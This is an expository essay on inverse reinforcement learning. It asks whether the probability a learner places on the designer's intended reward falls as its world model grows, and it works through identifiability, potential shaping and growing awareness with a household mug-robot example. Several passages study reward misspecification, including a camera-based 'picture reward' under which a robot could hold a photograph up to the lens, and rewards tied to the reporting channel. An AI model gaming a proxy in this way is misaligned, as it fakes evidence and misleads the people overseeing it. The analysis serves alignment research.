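# Does the probability of the intended reward shrink as a learner's world model grows richer?

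## What does it mean to put probability on the intended reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The rule that sets the reward is called the reward function, and people find it hard to write. A designer usually starts with a proxy, a simple rule that seems close to the real aim. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), the agent then tends to find a simple behaviour that scores well on the proxy but is not what the user intended, and the user has to make the rule more complicated.

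One solution is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward function from data, such as demonstrations by someone skilled at the task. The Bayesian form starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as demonstrations come in. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping a whole distribution instead of a single best guess: several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations, and in practice demonstrations are scarce.

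The learner's candidate reward functions may include the one the designer intended. A learner with a richer world model can tell more situations apart, so it can also express more reward functions, most of which nobody intended. Whether this lowers the probability of the intended reward depends a good deal on what "richer" and "intended" mean.

### A robot, a mug and Bayes' rule

Suppose a household robot looks after one mug. A state describes the situation as fully as the robot can represent it. There are four states, because the mug is either dirty or clean and either on the table or in the cupboard. The robot has two actions, wash and stow. Washing works only at the table, and a stowed mug stays in the cupboard. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A world model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and here each of these probabilities is 0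 or 1. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses a more general kind of world model, which takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

Suppose the robot considers two reward functions. The clean-mug reward, which the designer intended, gives one point for every minute the mug is clean and in the cupboard. The empty-table reward gives one point for every minute the table is bare. Under both, each minute of delay halves the value of a point.

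The owner now gives a demonstration in which she washes the dirty mug on the table and puts it away. To learn from this, the robot needs a likelihood, the probability of her actions if she were pursuing a given reward. Bajgar and colleagues use the standard assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. With the dirty mug on the table, washing is worth 1 and stowing 0 under the clean-mug reward, while washing is worth 1 and stowing 2 under the empty-table reward. If $\beta$ is 1, she washes with probability 0.73 under the clean-mug reward and 0.27 under the empty-table reward, a ratio of about 2.7. Her next step, stowing the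 clean mug, is equally likely under both rewards, so it doesn't help the robot tell them apart.

Bayes' rule makes each hypothesis's posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. Three such demonstrations multiply the odds of the clean-mug reward by about 20, so a robot that starts at even odds ends up assigning it 95% probability.

### The odds for a set of rewards

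A full hypothesis $h$ pairs a world model with a reward function. Sort the hypotheses into an intended set $I$ and an unintended set $U$, and write $D$ for the data. The posterior odds are then

$$\frac{P(I \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{\sum_{h \in I} P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h \in U} P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}.$$

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) proves a version of this for any set of reward functions. The proof takes the dynamics of the environment as given, so the state transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only the terms for the person's choices of action. If the learner is also unsure about the dynamics, the transition probabilities do not cancel. A hypothesis can then gain probability because its model of the dynamics is right, regardless of its reward function.

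Evidence enters the formula only through the likelihoods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* is emphatic that it has no other route. So if two hypotheses give the data the same probability, $P(D \mid h_1) = P(D \mid h_2)$, the likelihoods cancel and

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

If two candidate rewards agree about every datum the learner will ever receive, the odds between them stay at their prior value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point without using Bayes' rule, noting that two rewards that lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories produce identically distributed data, so no estimator using those data can tell them apart. In inverse reinforcement learning, the feasible set is the set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

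Suppose the cupboard has a camera and there is a third candidate, the picture reward, which gives one point for every minute the camera shows a clean mug. As long as the camera works, an owner pursuing the picture reward would act exactly like one pursuing the clean-mug reward. The clean-mug and picture rewards each start with a prior probability of 0.2, and the empty-table reward starts with 0.6. After three demonstrations, the clean-mug and picture rewards have each risen to about 0.47, and the empty-table reward has dropped to 0.07. More demonstrations of the same sort can raise the clean-mug reward's probability towards 0.5 but no higher.

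The example also shows that the robot can learn something about two hypotheses even when its data can't distinguish between them. It learns that the owner cares about clean mugs or pictures of them, but not which. More generally, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls a quantity nonidentifiable if the data add nothing about it once some other quantity is fixed, though its overall probability may still change. A demonstration with a cloth over the lens might show which of the two the owner cares about, so the tie depends on the kind of data as much as on the hypotheses.

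When the data distinguish between two rewards, it takes little data to overcome a poor prior. Suppose the empty-table reward starts out a thousand times more probable than the clean-mug reward. A likelihood ratio of 100,000 in favor of the clean-mug reward is enough to push the empty-table reward below 1%, and twelve demonstrations of mug-washing supply it. But the picture reward fits the demonstrations as well as the clean-mug reward does, so more of them would never remove even a two-to-one prior advantage for the picture reward. A growing hypothesis space can therefore lower the probability of the intended reward mainly by adding rivals that fit the data equally well.

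### How a hypothesis space grows

A world model can become richer in several ways. The learner may draw finer distinctions between states, splitting "clean" into "looks clean" and "free of germs". It may model more of the mechanisms around it, including the camera, the wire that carries the picture, and the person who rates the day's work. Or it may consider more reward functions over the states it already has, such as one that rewards a clean mug wherever the mug is.

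These changes tend to come together. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions with four states and 256 with eight, so finer states add new candidates, as do new mechanisms. Cohen and colleagues discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis, including the one that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. A hypothesis like that, which ties reward to a link in the reporting channel, is proximal, while one that ties reward to the mug itself is distal.

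Philosophers and economists who study how beliefs should change when someone thinks of new possibilities have a more useful division for present purposes. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) credits it to the economists Karni and Vierø. In a refinement, the learner splits old hypotheses into finer ones, and the space as a whole covers what it covered before. For instance:

- Before: clean mug 0.5, empty table 0.5.
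- After: mug that looks clean 0.3, mug free of germs 0.2, empty table 0.5.

In an expansion, the learner adds a hypothesis that none of the old ones covered:

- Before: clean mug in the cupboard 0.5, empty table 0.5.
- After: clean mug in the cupboard 0.4, empty table 0.4, clean mug anywhere 0.2.

Adding finer states is usually refinement, and adding candidate rewards over the old states is expansion. Adding a new mechanism can be either. If the old "clean mug" hypothesis didn't cover cameras, the learner splits it, which is refinement. If the old model assumed that pictures are always accurate, a hypothesis about a faked picture is new, which is expansion. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, allow for cases that mix the two, and real learners will mostly be mixed in this way.

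Both numerical examples obey a rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, which says that the old hypotheses keep the same relative probabilities when new ones are added. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) presents a learner that roughly follows this rule. Its agent discovers new state variables, new actions and new factors that its reward depends on, and it carries the old relative probabilities over into the priors for the larger space. But Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality requires the rule in general, and Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues against it with a simple example. Someone with no relevant information gives three options a third each, then realises that one of them is really two. It seems reasonable to give each of the four a quarter. The option that split then rises from a third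 to a half and the other two fall to a quarter each, so the ratios between the original options change without any new evidence.

Statisticians meet the same effect when they give equal priors to whatever hypotheses they have listed. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (Mulder, 2026) describes a case where the posterior probability of one ordering of four group means fell from 0.80 to 0.31 because the analyst added more orderings to the list. Mulder's remedy is to derive every prior from a single distribution over the underlying parameters, so that it no longer matters how the analyst divides the space. In reward learning, then, refinement takes probability from an old hypothesis only if the learner also resets its priors. Refinement can still lower the probability of the intended reward. If the designer meant a mug free of germs, only part of the 0.5 on "clean mug" was on the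 reward she intended, and after the split that part is 0.2.

When the hypothesis space expands and the old ratios hold, every new hypothesis with positive probability lowers the probability of each old one, but the probability of $I$ can still rise if the new hypothesis belongs to it. Pettigrew reports a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani in which a new possibility falls under an old description. A guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, who is a tenant. The guest then realises there may be another tenant. "Bob" and "a tenant" had the same probability before, and a rule that keeps them equal would rule out the other tenant as the singer. The intended set can gain members in the same way as "a tenant". In the expansion example, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if the designer insists on the cupboard, and rises to 0.6 if she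 is happy with a clean mug anywhere.

### Which rewards count as intended

In the strictest sense, the intended reward is one exact function, with every number as the designer would have set it. A looser sense includes every function that induces the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes the function but not the best policy. The loosest sense includes every function that leads to results the designer would accept in the situations that matter, even if the robot behaves differently.

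*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to think about the choice. It models the data source as a function $f$ of the true reward, and whatever the designer wants to compute from the learned reward, such as a best policy, as another function $g$. Ambiguity in the data is harmless if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. In the kitchen with a working camera, the clean-mug and picture rewards have the same $f$ and the same $g$. In a kitchen where the robot could hold a photograph up to the lens, their best policies differ. The picture reward is therefore an acceptable variant in the first kitchen and a failure in the second, so after the three demonstrations the intended set has a probability of 0.93 in the first and 0.47 in the second.

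The meanings differ even more when rewards are continuous. Suppose a fully clean mug is worth some number $w$ between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely beforehand, and the designer had 0.7 in mind. The probability that $w$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of 0.7 is $\varepsilon$, which shrinks to zero as the interval narrows, so the probability of exactly 0.7 is zero. The same is true under any continuous prior. A hypothesis with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, so data may make the learner almost certain that $w$ is between 0.69 and 0.71 but can't raise the probability of the exact function above zero.

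Now suppose washing reduces the reward by 0.15 and a quick rinse reduces it by 0.05, with a rinsed mug worth half as much as a washed one. The robot's best choice is to wash if $w$ is above 0.2, to rinse if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise to leave the mug dirty. Before any data, the exact function has probability 0, and the functions that induce the intended behaviour have probability 0.8. If the designer would also accept a rinse, the acceptable variants have probability 0.9. "Behaviour" must mean the best action here, because a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities shift slightly with every change in $w$. Only the exact function would match those probabilities, so requiring a match would bring the probability back to 0.

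A prior can give the exact function a positive probability. Cohen and colleagues use a countable list of world models, each with positive weight. Mulder describes priors that put positive probability on an exact value, typically zero. This makes sense for a claim like "the colour of the mug is worth nothing", but less sense for a claim that something is worth exactly 0.7. *Bayesian tests of symmetry for the generalized von Mises distribution* (2021) replaces the exact value with a small interval around it, on the grounds that this is usually the more realistic hypothesis. For rewards, using an interval is a step towards counting acceptable variants as well as the exact function.

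On the exact reading, the intended reward therefore has probability zero under a continuous prior, and enriching the world model cannot lower it. The question remains open on the looser readings. Take a sequence of hypothesis spaces $H_1, H_2, H_3, \ldots$, each richer than the last by refinement, expansion or both. Let $P_n$ be the learner's prior on $H_n$, and let $I_n$ be the hypotheses in $H_n$ whose rewards count as intended under one fixed meaning of the word. The question is then whether, for the same data $D$, the posterior mass $P_n(I_n \mid D)$ falls towards zero, levels off or rises as $n$ grows.

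## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

More data can't rule out a reward function that fits the data as well as the intended one, so it matters how many there are. To count them, we can assume the learner already knows how the environment works and exactly what the demonstrator would do in every state. Any remaining ambiguity then comes from the problem itself, not from a shortage of demonstrations.

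### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found the basic condition in 2000. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates it for rewards that depend only on the state the agent arrives in. Here $R$ is the list of these rewards, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the same table under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value that a point keeps after one step of delay, which is a half in the mug's kitchen. If $W$ lists the value of arriving in each state and following $\pi$ from there, then $W = R + \gamma P_\pi W$, so $W = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$.

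An agent that takes action $a$ once and then goes back to $\pi$ can expect $P_a W$. If it sticks to $\pi$ throughout, it can expect $P_\pi W$. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, so $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ if and only if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality for each state.

Suppose the mug's owner always washes a dirty mug on the table and stows a clean one. In the cupboard both actions do nothing, so only two inequalities have any content:

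$$R_{\text{clean, cupboard}} \ge R_{\text{clean, table}}, \qquad R_{\text{clean, table}} + R_{\text{clean, cupboard}} \ge 2R_{\text{dirty, cupboard}}.$$

Of the 16 rewards whose values are all 0 or 1, eight satisfy both conditions. They include the clean-mug reward, a reward for a clean mug anywhere, and even a reward for a dirty mug on the table. The last qualifies because both actions move the mug out of that state and nothing brings it back.

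The all-zero reward is also among the eight, and it would fit the behaviour in any environment. If every entry of $R$ is zero, the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$ for every policy, including the demonstrator's. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule this reward out. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise a zero-reward agent would sometimes misidentify an agent with real goals, because the two may happen to behave identically.

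Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the best behaviour either. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same best behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh treat this as a choice of units and set it aside. They worry more about rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the current environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may get reward only from x, or also from a square y that it passes on the way.

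Ng and Russell chose one reward function from the many that fit the behaviour. They favoured rewards under which the demonstrated action is much better than the alternatives, and they penalised large rewards so that most states would have zero reward. For a learner that assigns probabilities to reward functions, a preference like this belongs in the prior.

### Potential shaping

A year earlier, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a much larger family of rewards with the same best policy. Take a reward $r(s,a)$ that depends on the state and the action, choose any function $\varphi$ of the state, called a potential, and set

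$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s')] - \varphi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent now gains or loses points whenever the potential changes. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the extra terms add up, on average, to

$$\big(\gamma\varphi(s_1) - \varphi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\varphi(s_2) - \varphi(s_1)\big) + \cdots = -\varphi(s_0).$$

All the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which the agent can't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the value of every action in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\varphi(s)$, so the differences in value between actions stay the same.

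In the kitchen, potential shaping can subtract points for one action and return them at the next. Suppose the clean-mug reward is one point for stowing a clean mug and one for each further minute it spends in the cupboard. A clean mug on the table has a potential of −30, and every other state has a potential of 0. Shaping then subtracts 15 points for washing the dirty mug and adds 30 for stowing it a minute later. Since a minute's delay halves the value of a point, the two changes cancel, and washing is still worth 1 point more than stowing the mug dirty.

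### Counting what behaviour leaves open

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only inequalities, and these usually leave a region of rewards with as many dimensions as the whole space. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. The standard model is an entropy-regularised agent, which collects its reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them over the actions. Its policy is

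$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda},$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ to the agent and $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. This is close to the Boltzmann-rational owner of the mug, except that the values include future entropy bonuses.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The learner knows the first term on the right from watching the agent, but it doesn't know $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour does not constrain $V$. For any function of the state, exactly one reward has that function as its value function and $\pi$ as its optimal policy. So any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, and the potential is the difference between their value functions.

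With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a reward function consists of $SA$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a fully known policy gives only $S(A-1)$ independent constraints on the reward and leaves $S$ dimensions undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy fixes 30 of the 40 dimensions and leaves 10. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, it fixes 3,000 of 4,000 and leaves 1,000. The number of undetermined dimensions grows with the number of states, but their share of the total stays at $1/A$, a quarter in both examples. One of them is always a constant added to every reward, which is harmless because the agent gets it whatever it does.

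The constant share depends on letting rewards vary only with the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let them vary with the next state, which raises the number of unknowns to $S^2A$. The policy still fixes only $S(A-1)$, because rewards affect it only through their average over next states. A learner may instead be justified in assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the action. Cao and colleagues show that if each action's outcome is also certain, a single policy identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. With 4 actions, the counts are as follows.

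| What the reward depends on | Unknowns, 10 states | Undetermined | Unknowns, 1,000 states | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only, all states linked | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| State and action | 40 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| State, action and next state | 400 | 370 | 4,000,000 | 3,997,000 |

So as the number of states grows, the undetermined share can fall towards zero, stay constant or approach one, depending on which reward functions the learner considers.

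Economists have the same number of unknowns when they infer rewards from behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the entropy-regularised agent is equivalent to a standard econometric model in which a person always takes the best option but feels random shocks that the observer can't see. If the shocks are scaled suitably, the two models produce the same policy and the same distribution of data. Behaviour alone can't identify the reward, so a common remedy in econometrics, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar, is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. This gives the learner $S$ equations for the $S$ unknown values, which it can then solve.

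### Why the undetermined part can matter

The leftover dimensions do no harm in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational policy, they rank all policies in that environment in the same order, so a learner could plan equally well with either.

Now suppose the owner buys a machine that washes the mug and puts it straight in the cupboard. Washing still earns 1 point under the clean-mug reward. Under the version with the deposit, the robot still loses 15 points for washing, but it never gets the 30-point refund because the mug never stands clean on the table, so the robot puts the mug away dirty.

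The cancellation fails in the new kitchen because $r'(s,a)$ contains an average over next states, which the robot computed with the old kitchen's transition probabilities. If the robot had stored the term as $\gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$ and applied it to where the mug actually went, the cancellation would have worked in both kitchens. But the owner's behaviour in the old kitchen gives the robot no reason to prefer that form.

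A different discount factor also stops the term from cancelling, and in this case storing the term more carefully doesn't help. Suppose the robot learns in the original kitchen but plans with a discount factor of 0.2. It loses 15 points by washing the mug and values the points it gets back later at only 6. The clean mug adds 0.25 points, so washing has a total value of −8.75, and the robot again leaves the mug dirty.

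Two rewards that agree about every choice in one environment can favour opposite choices in another. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that steps right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for any of these three moves, while another takes away 1 point for a move straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point for choosing right. If each reward gives the mirror-image moves to the left the opposite values, the two agree about every choice on the slippery grid. On dry ground, where the agent always goes where it steps, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

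Their general theorem covers any rewards that may depend on the next state. It uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are as opposed as possible. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, then for any behaviour, the set of rewards that fit it contains pairs at distance 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference. This is a worst-case result, so a learner whose prior gives little weight to the opposed rewards may still do well. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards, the learned reward may be close to the true one with high probability.

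### Learning from more than one environment

If two reward functions lead to different behaviour in a new environment, a learner can tell them apart by watching the demonstrator in both the old environment and the new one. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, two fully known policies provide 6,000 numbers for 4,000 unknown reward values.

Cao and colleagues prove that this is enough if the environments differ in the right way. Suppose the demonstrator keeps the same reward but faces transition probabilities $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$ in one case, and $\tilde T$ and $\tilde\gamma$ in the other. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant if the equations

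$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

have no solution in which $w$ and $\tilde w$ both vary from state to state. Each side is a change to the reward that one environment would hide. A reward can stay ambiguous only if some change hides in both.

This condition is awkward to check, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces it to calculating the rank of a matrix. The matrix has a block of rows for each action $a$, formed by placing $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ side by side. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2S - 1$, where $S$ is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states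 and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. For $n$ experts, a similar matrix must have rank $nS - 1$.

If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The stacked differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others must have rank $S - 1$. In the mug's kitchen, the required rank is 3, but the actual rank is only 2 because nothing puts a dirty mug on the table. The rank rises to 3 if the owner has a third action, drinking from a clean mug on the table, which leaves it there dirty. Together, the behaviour of an impatient owner and a patient one would then reveal the whole reward. Here a richer environment removes ambiguity, since the extra action creates choices that show what the owner wants.

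A deadline can also help identify the reward in a single environment. If the reward stays the same over time, the demonstrator's behaviour still changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that these changes identify the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the reward at the end, the demonstrator can reach every state by a common time, and the actions sufficiently vary the time spent in different states.

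In practice the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, and when environments barely differ, it must rely on small differences between noisy estimates. Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition holds for the true transition matrices if every estimated matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one and the second-smallest singular value of the estimated stack exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2A}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$.

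A learner that can design the environments needs very few of them to infer the reward. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities over a fixed set of states and then see the agent's whole policy. The experimenter first has the agent choose between the states in many pairs at once, which halves the candidates for the best state in each experiment. The same procedure finds the worst state. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which shows where each state's reward lies between the worst and the best.

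The number of experiments grows only as $\log(S/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in each state's reward. With 1,000 states and an allowed error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 27 experiments are enough. A million states would need about 47. But each experiment reveals a choice in every state, so the amount of data still grows with $S$.

Real experimenters have less control. For a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to rule out remaining reward functions with the most total prior probability. If the best possible strategy rules out a given amount of probability in $n$ experiments, this one comes within $\varepsilon$ of that amount after at most $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ is an upper bound on the total to be ruled out. They tested this on mazes with 100 squares, in which one square was worth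 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square still averaged more than 5 points.

Some ambiguity remains however many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one, like the weather. They prove that if the state includes such a variable, the reward can't be identified from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment. A person who gets a bonus on sunny days gets it whatever she does, so the bonus doesn't affect her choices. Ten independent on-off variables of this kind have 1,024 joint settings, and each setting can have its own bonus.

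This matters for a learner whose world model is growing, because much of what the model adds will be beyond the demonstrator's control. The hidden bonuses are harmless while the learner can't control these things either. If the learner becomes able to change something the demonstrator could only watch, it will act on whatever bonus its prior assigns to it.

However, a learner often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learned in two environments will work in a third if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They give a rank test for this condition. In a windy grid with 400 states, they could not identify the reward with any number of experts, but after four experts with different winds, the learned reward produced the right behaviour under any other wind. In a model of a firm's investments with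 exogenous productivity, they could not identify the reward because the stacked matrix had rank 552 and identification required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, they could recover it exactly.

Richer environments can shrink the set of reward functions that fit the demonstrator's behaviour, while finer distinctions between states enlarge it. If a world model gains states faster than the demonstrator encounters situations that distinguish them, the behaviour leaves more of the reward function undetermined.

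### How much data the set requires

So far the learner has known the demonstrator's policy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, even finding out which rewards fit becomes difficult. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study the feasible set in linear environments, where the transition probabilities and rewards are both weighted sums of known features. They prove that any algorithm that reliably approximates the feasible set needs a number of samples from the demonstrator at least proportional to the number of states $S$, although linear structure usually removes this dependence. The bound holds even if the demonstrator never randomises and the learner can ask what she would do in any state.

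A learner that already knows the expert's policy does not face this obstacle. Regardless of the number of states, it needs about $H^5d(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of exploring the environment, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the episode length, $\varepsilon$ the allowed error and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test of whether a reward fits with a measure of how badly it fits, which is the amount an agent with that reward would lose by copying the expert. Suppose an expert values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. A reward that assigns 1 to the cake and 0.99 to the muffin fails the yes-or-no test, but an agent with that reward would lose only 0.01 by copying the expert. If the reward instead assigns 1 to the soup and −1 to the other two, the agent would lose 2.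 Their algorithm estimates this loss for any given reward. In linear environments it needs about $H^3 d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, again regardless of the number of states, and the same order of exploration as before.

The new measure needs less data but does not remove the ambiguity. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup also loses only 0.01, although it is badly wrong about the cake and the soup. The expert never chooses between those two, so her behaviour gives no evidence about them.

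Learning can be fast where behaviour does carry evidence about the reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study entropy-regularised agents whose reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cut the typical error by a factor of ten. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in deterministic environments, where some reward of the assumed form does explain the expert.

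The error measure counts errors more heavily along directions in weight space that affect behaviour more. The main theorem assumes that every direction has some effect. If some have none, the analysis still applies to the remaining directions, and the ones excluded are the same whatever the true weights are. More demonstrations then help determine the weights along the directions that affect behaviour, but give no information about the others.

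### What the posterior does with the rest

All these results describe sets of rewards without assigning probabilities to the rewards in them. To assign probabilities, a learner needs a prior. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, which updates a prior over rewards using the Boltzmann likelihood of each action, as the robot did with the mug.

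Ng and Russell's condition can't exclude the all-zero reward, but demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational owner can provide strong evidence against it. Under the all-zero reward, she has nothing to gain, so she would wash or stow with probability 0.5 each. Under the clean-mug reward, she takes each of the two right steps with probability 0.73. Ten full demonstrations then favour the clean-mug reward over the all-zero reward by about 2,000 to one.

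Potential shaping survives. It lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves the Boltzmann probabilities as they were. To see what this does to the posterior, describe each reward by the policy $\pi$ it produces and by the remaining numbers $v$, one for each state, that the policy leaves open. The likelihood depends only on $\pi$, so

$$P(\pi, v \mid D) = P(\pi \mid D)\,P(v \mid \pi).$$

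The last factor contains no data, so $v$ is nonidentifiable: once the learner knows the policy, more demonstrations add nothing about it.

Suppose the robot has established that the owner follows the clean-mug reward, with or without a deposit. Let the refund be $x$ points instead of 30, with $x/2$ deducted for washing, and let the prior for $x$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, independent of the policy. A million demonstrations in the old kitchen leave the distribution of $x$ unchanged. When the washing machine arrives, washing is worth $1 - x/2$, so the robot puts the mug away dirty if $x$ is above 2, which has a probability of 42%. That probability would soon fall if the robot watched the owner use the machine. But each time the robot splits a state into finer ones, it acquires more numbers like $x$, and their probabilities come from the prior until the owner's choices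 depend on them.

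## What happens when the learner must also model human error and ignorance?

So far the robot has known how the mug's owner chooses actions given her reward, either by always taking the best one or by following the Boltzmann rule. Real people forget, procrastinate and misjudge, often in systematic ways that random noise doesn't capture. If the owner leaves a dirty mug on the table overnight, she may not mind dirty mugs, or she may mind and have forgotten this one. A realistic learner has to infer both what she wants and how her wants lead to actions, from her behaviour alone.

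### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner $p$ as a procedure that turns what a person wants, given as a reward function $R$, into a policy for acting. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner has full knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state.

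Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy $\pi$ there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$.

The mug's kitchen has 16 reward functions with values of 0 or 1, and 16 policies that never randomise. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are $16^{16}$ planners. For any reward, including the clean-mug reward, exactly one in 16 planners assigns it the owner's policy $\pi$. If the robot starts with all planners equally likely, then $P(\pi \mid R) = 1/16$ for every reward $R$, so learning her whole policy doesn't change the probability of any reward.

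Watching the demonstrator in more kitchens doesn't help. In the earlier case, two well-chosen environments could identify a reward because the demonstrator followed the same known rule in both. Here, a planner for two kitchens has a separate entry for what she does in each, and if all such planners are equally likely, her behaviour in the second kitchen is as uninformative as in the first. Her behaviour is evidence about the reward only if the learner assumes something about the planner.

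Ignorance of this kind can lead to high regret, which is the gap between a policy's value and that of the best policy. Behaviour alone can't rule out the reward for which the best and worst policies differ most in value, or the negative of that reward. The value of the robot's policy lies somewhere between those of the best and worst policies, so its regret is at least half that difference under one of the two rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

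### Can simplicity pick out the intended pair?

The usual way to avoid such a result is to use a prior that favours simple hypotheses. In its most general form, this prior gives a pair $(p,R)$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K(p,R)}$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(p,R)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the pair, so each extra bit halves the probability.

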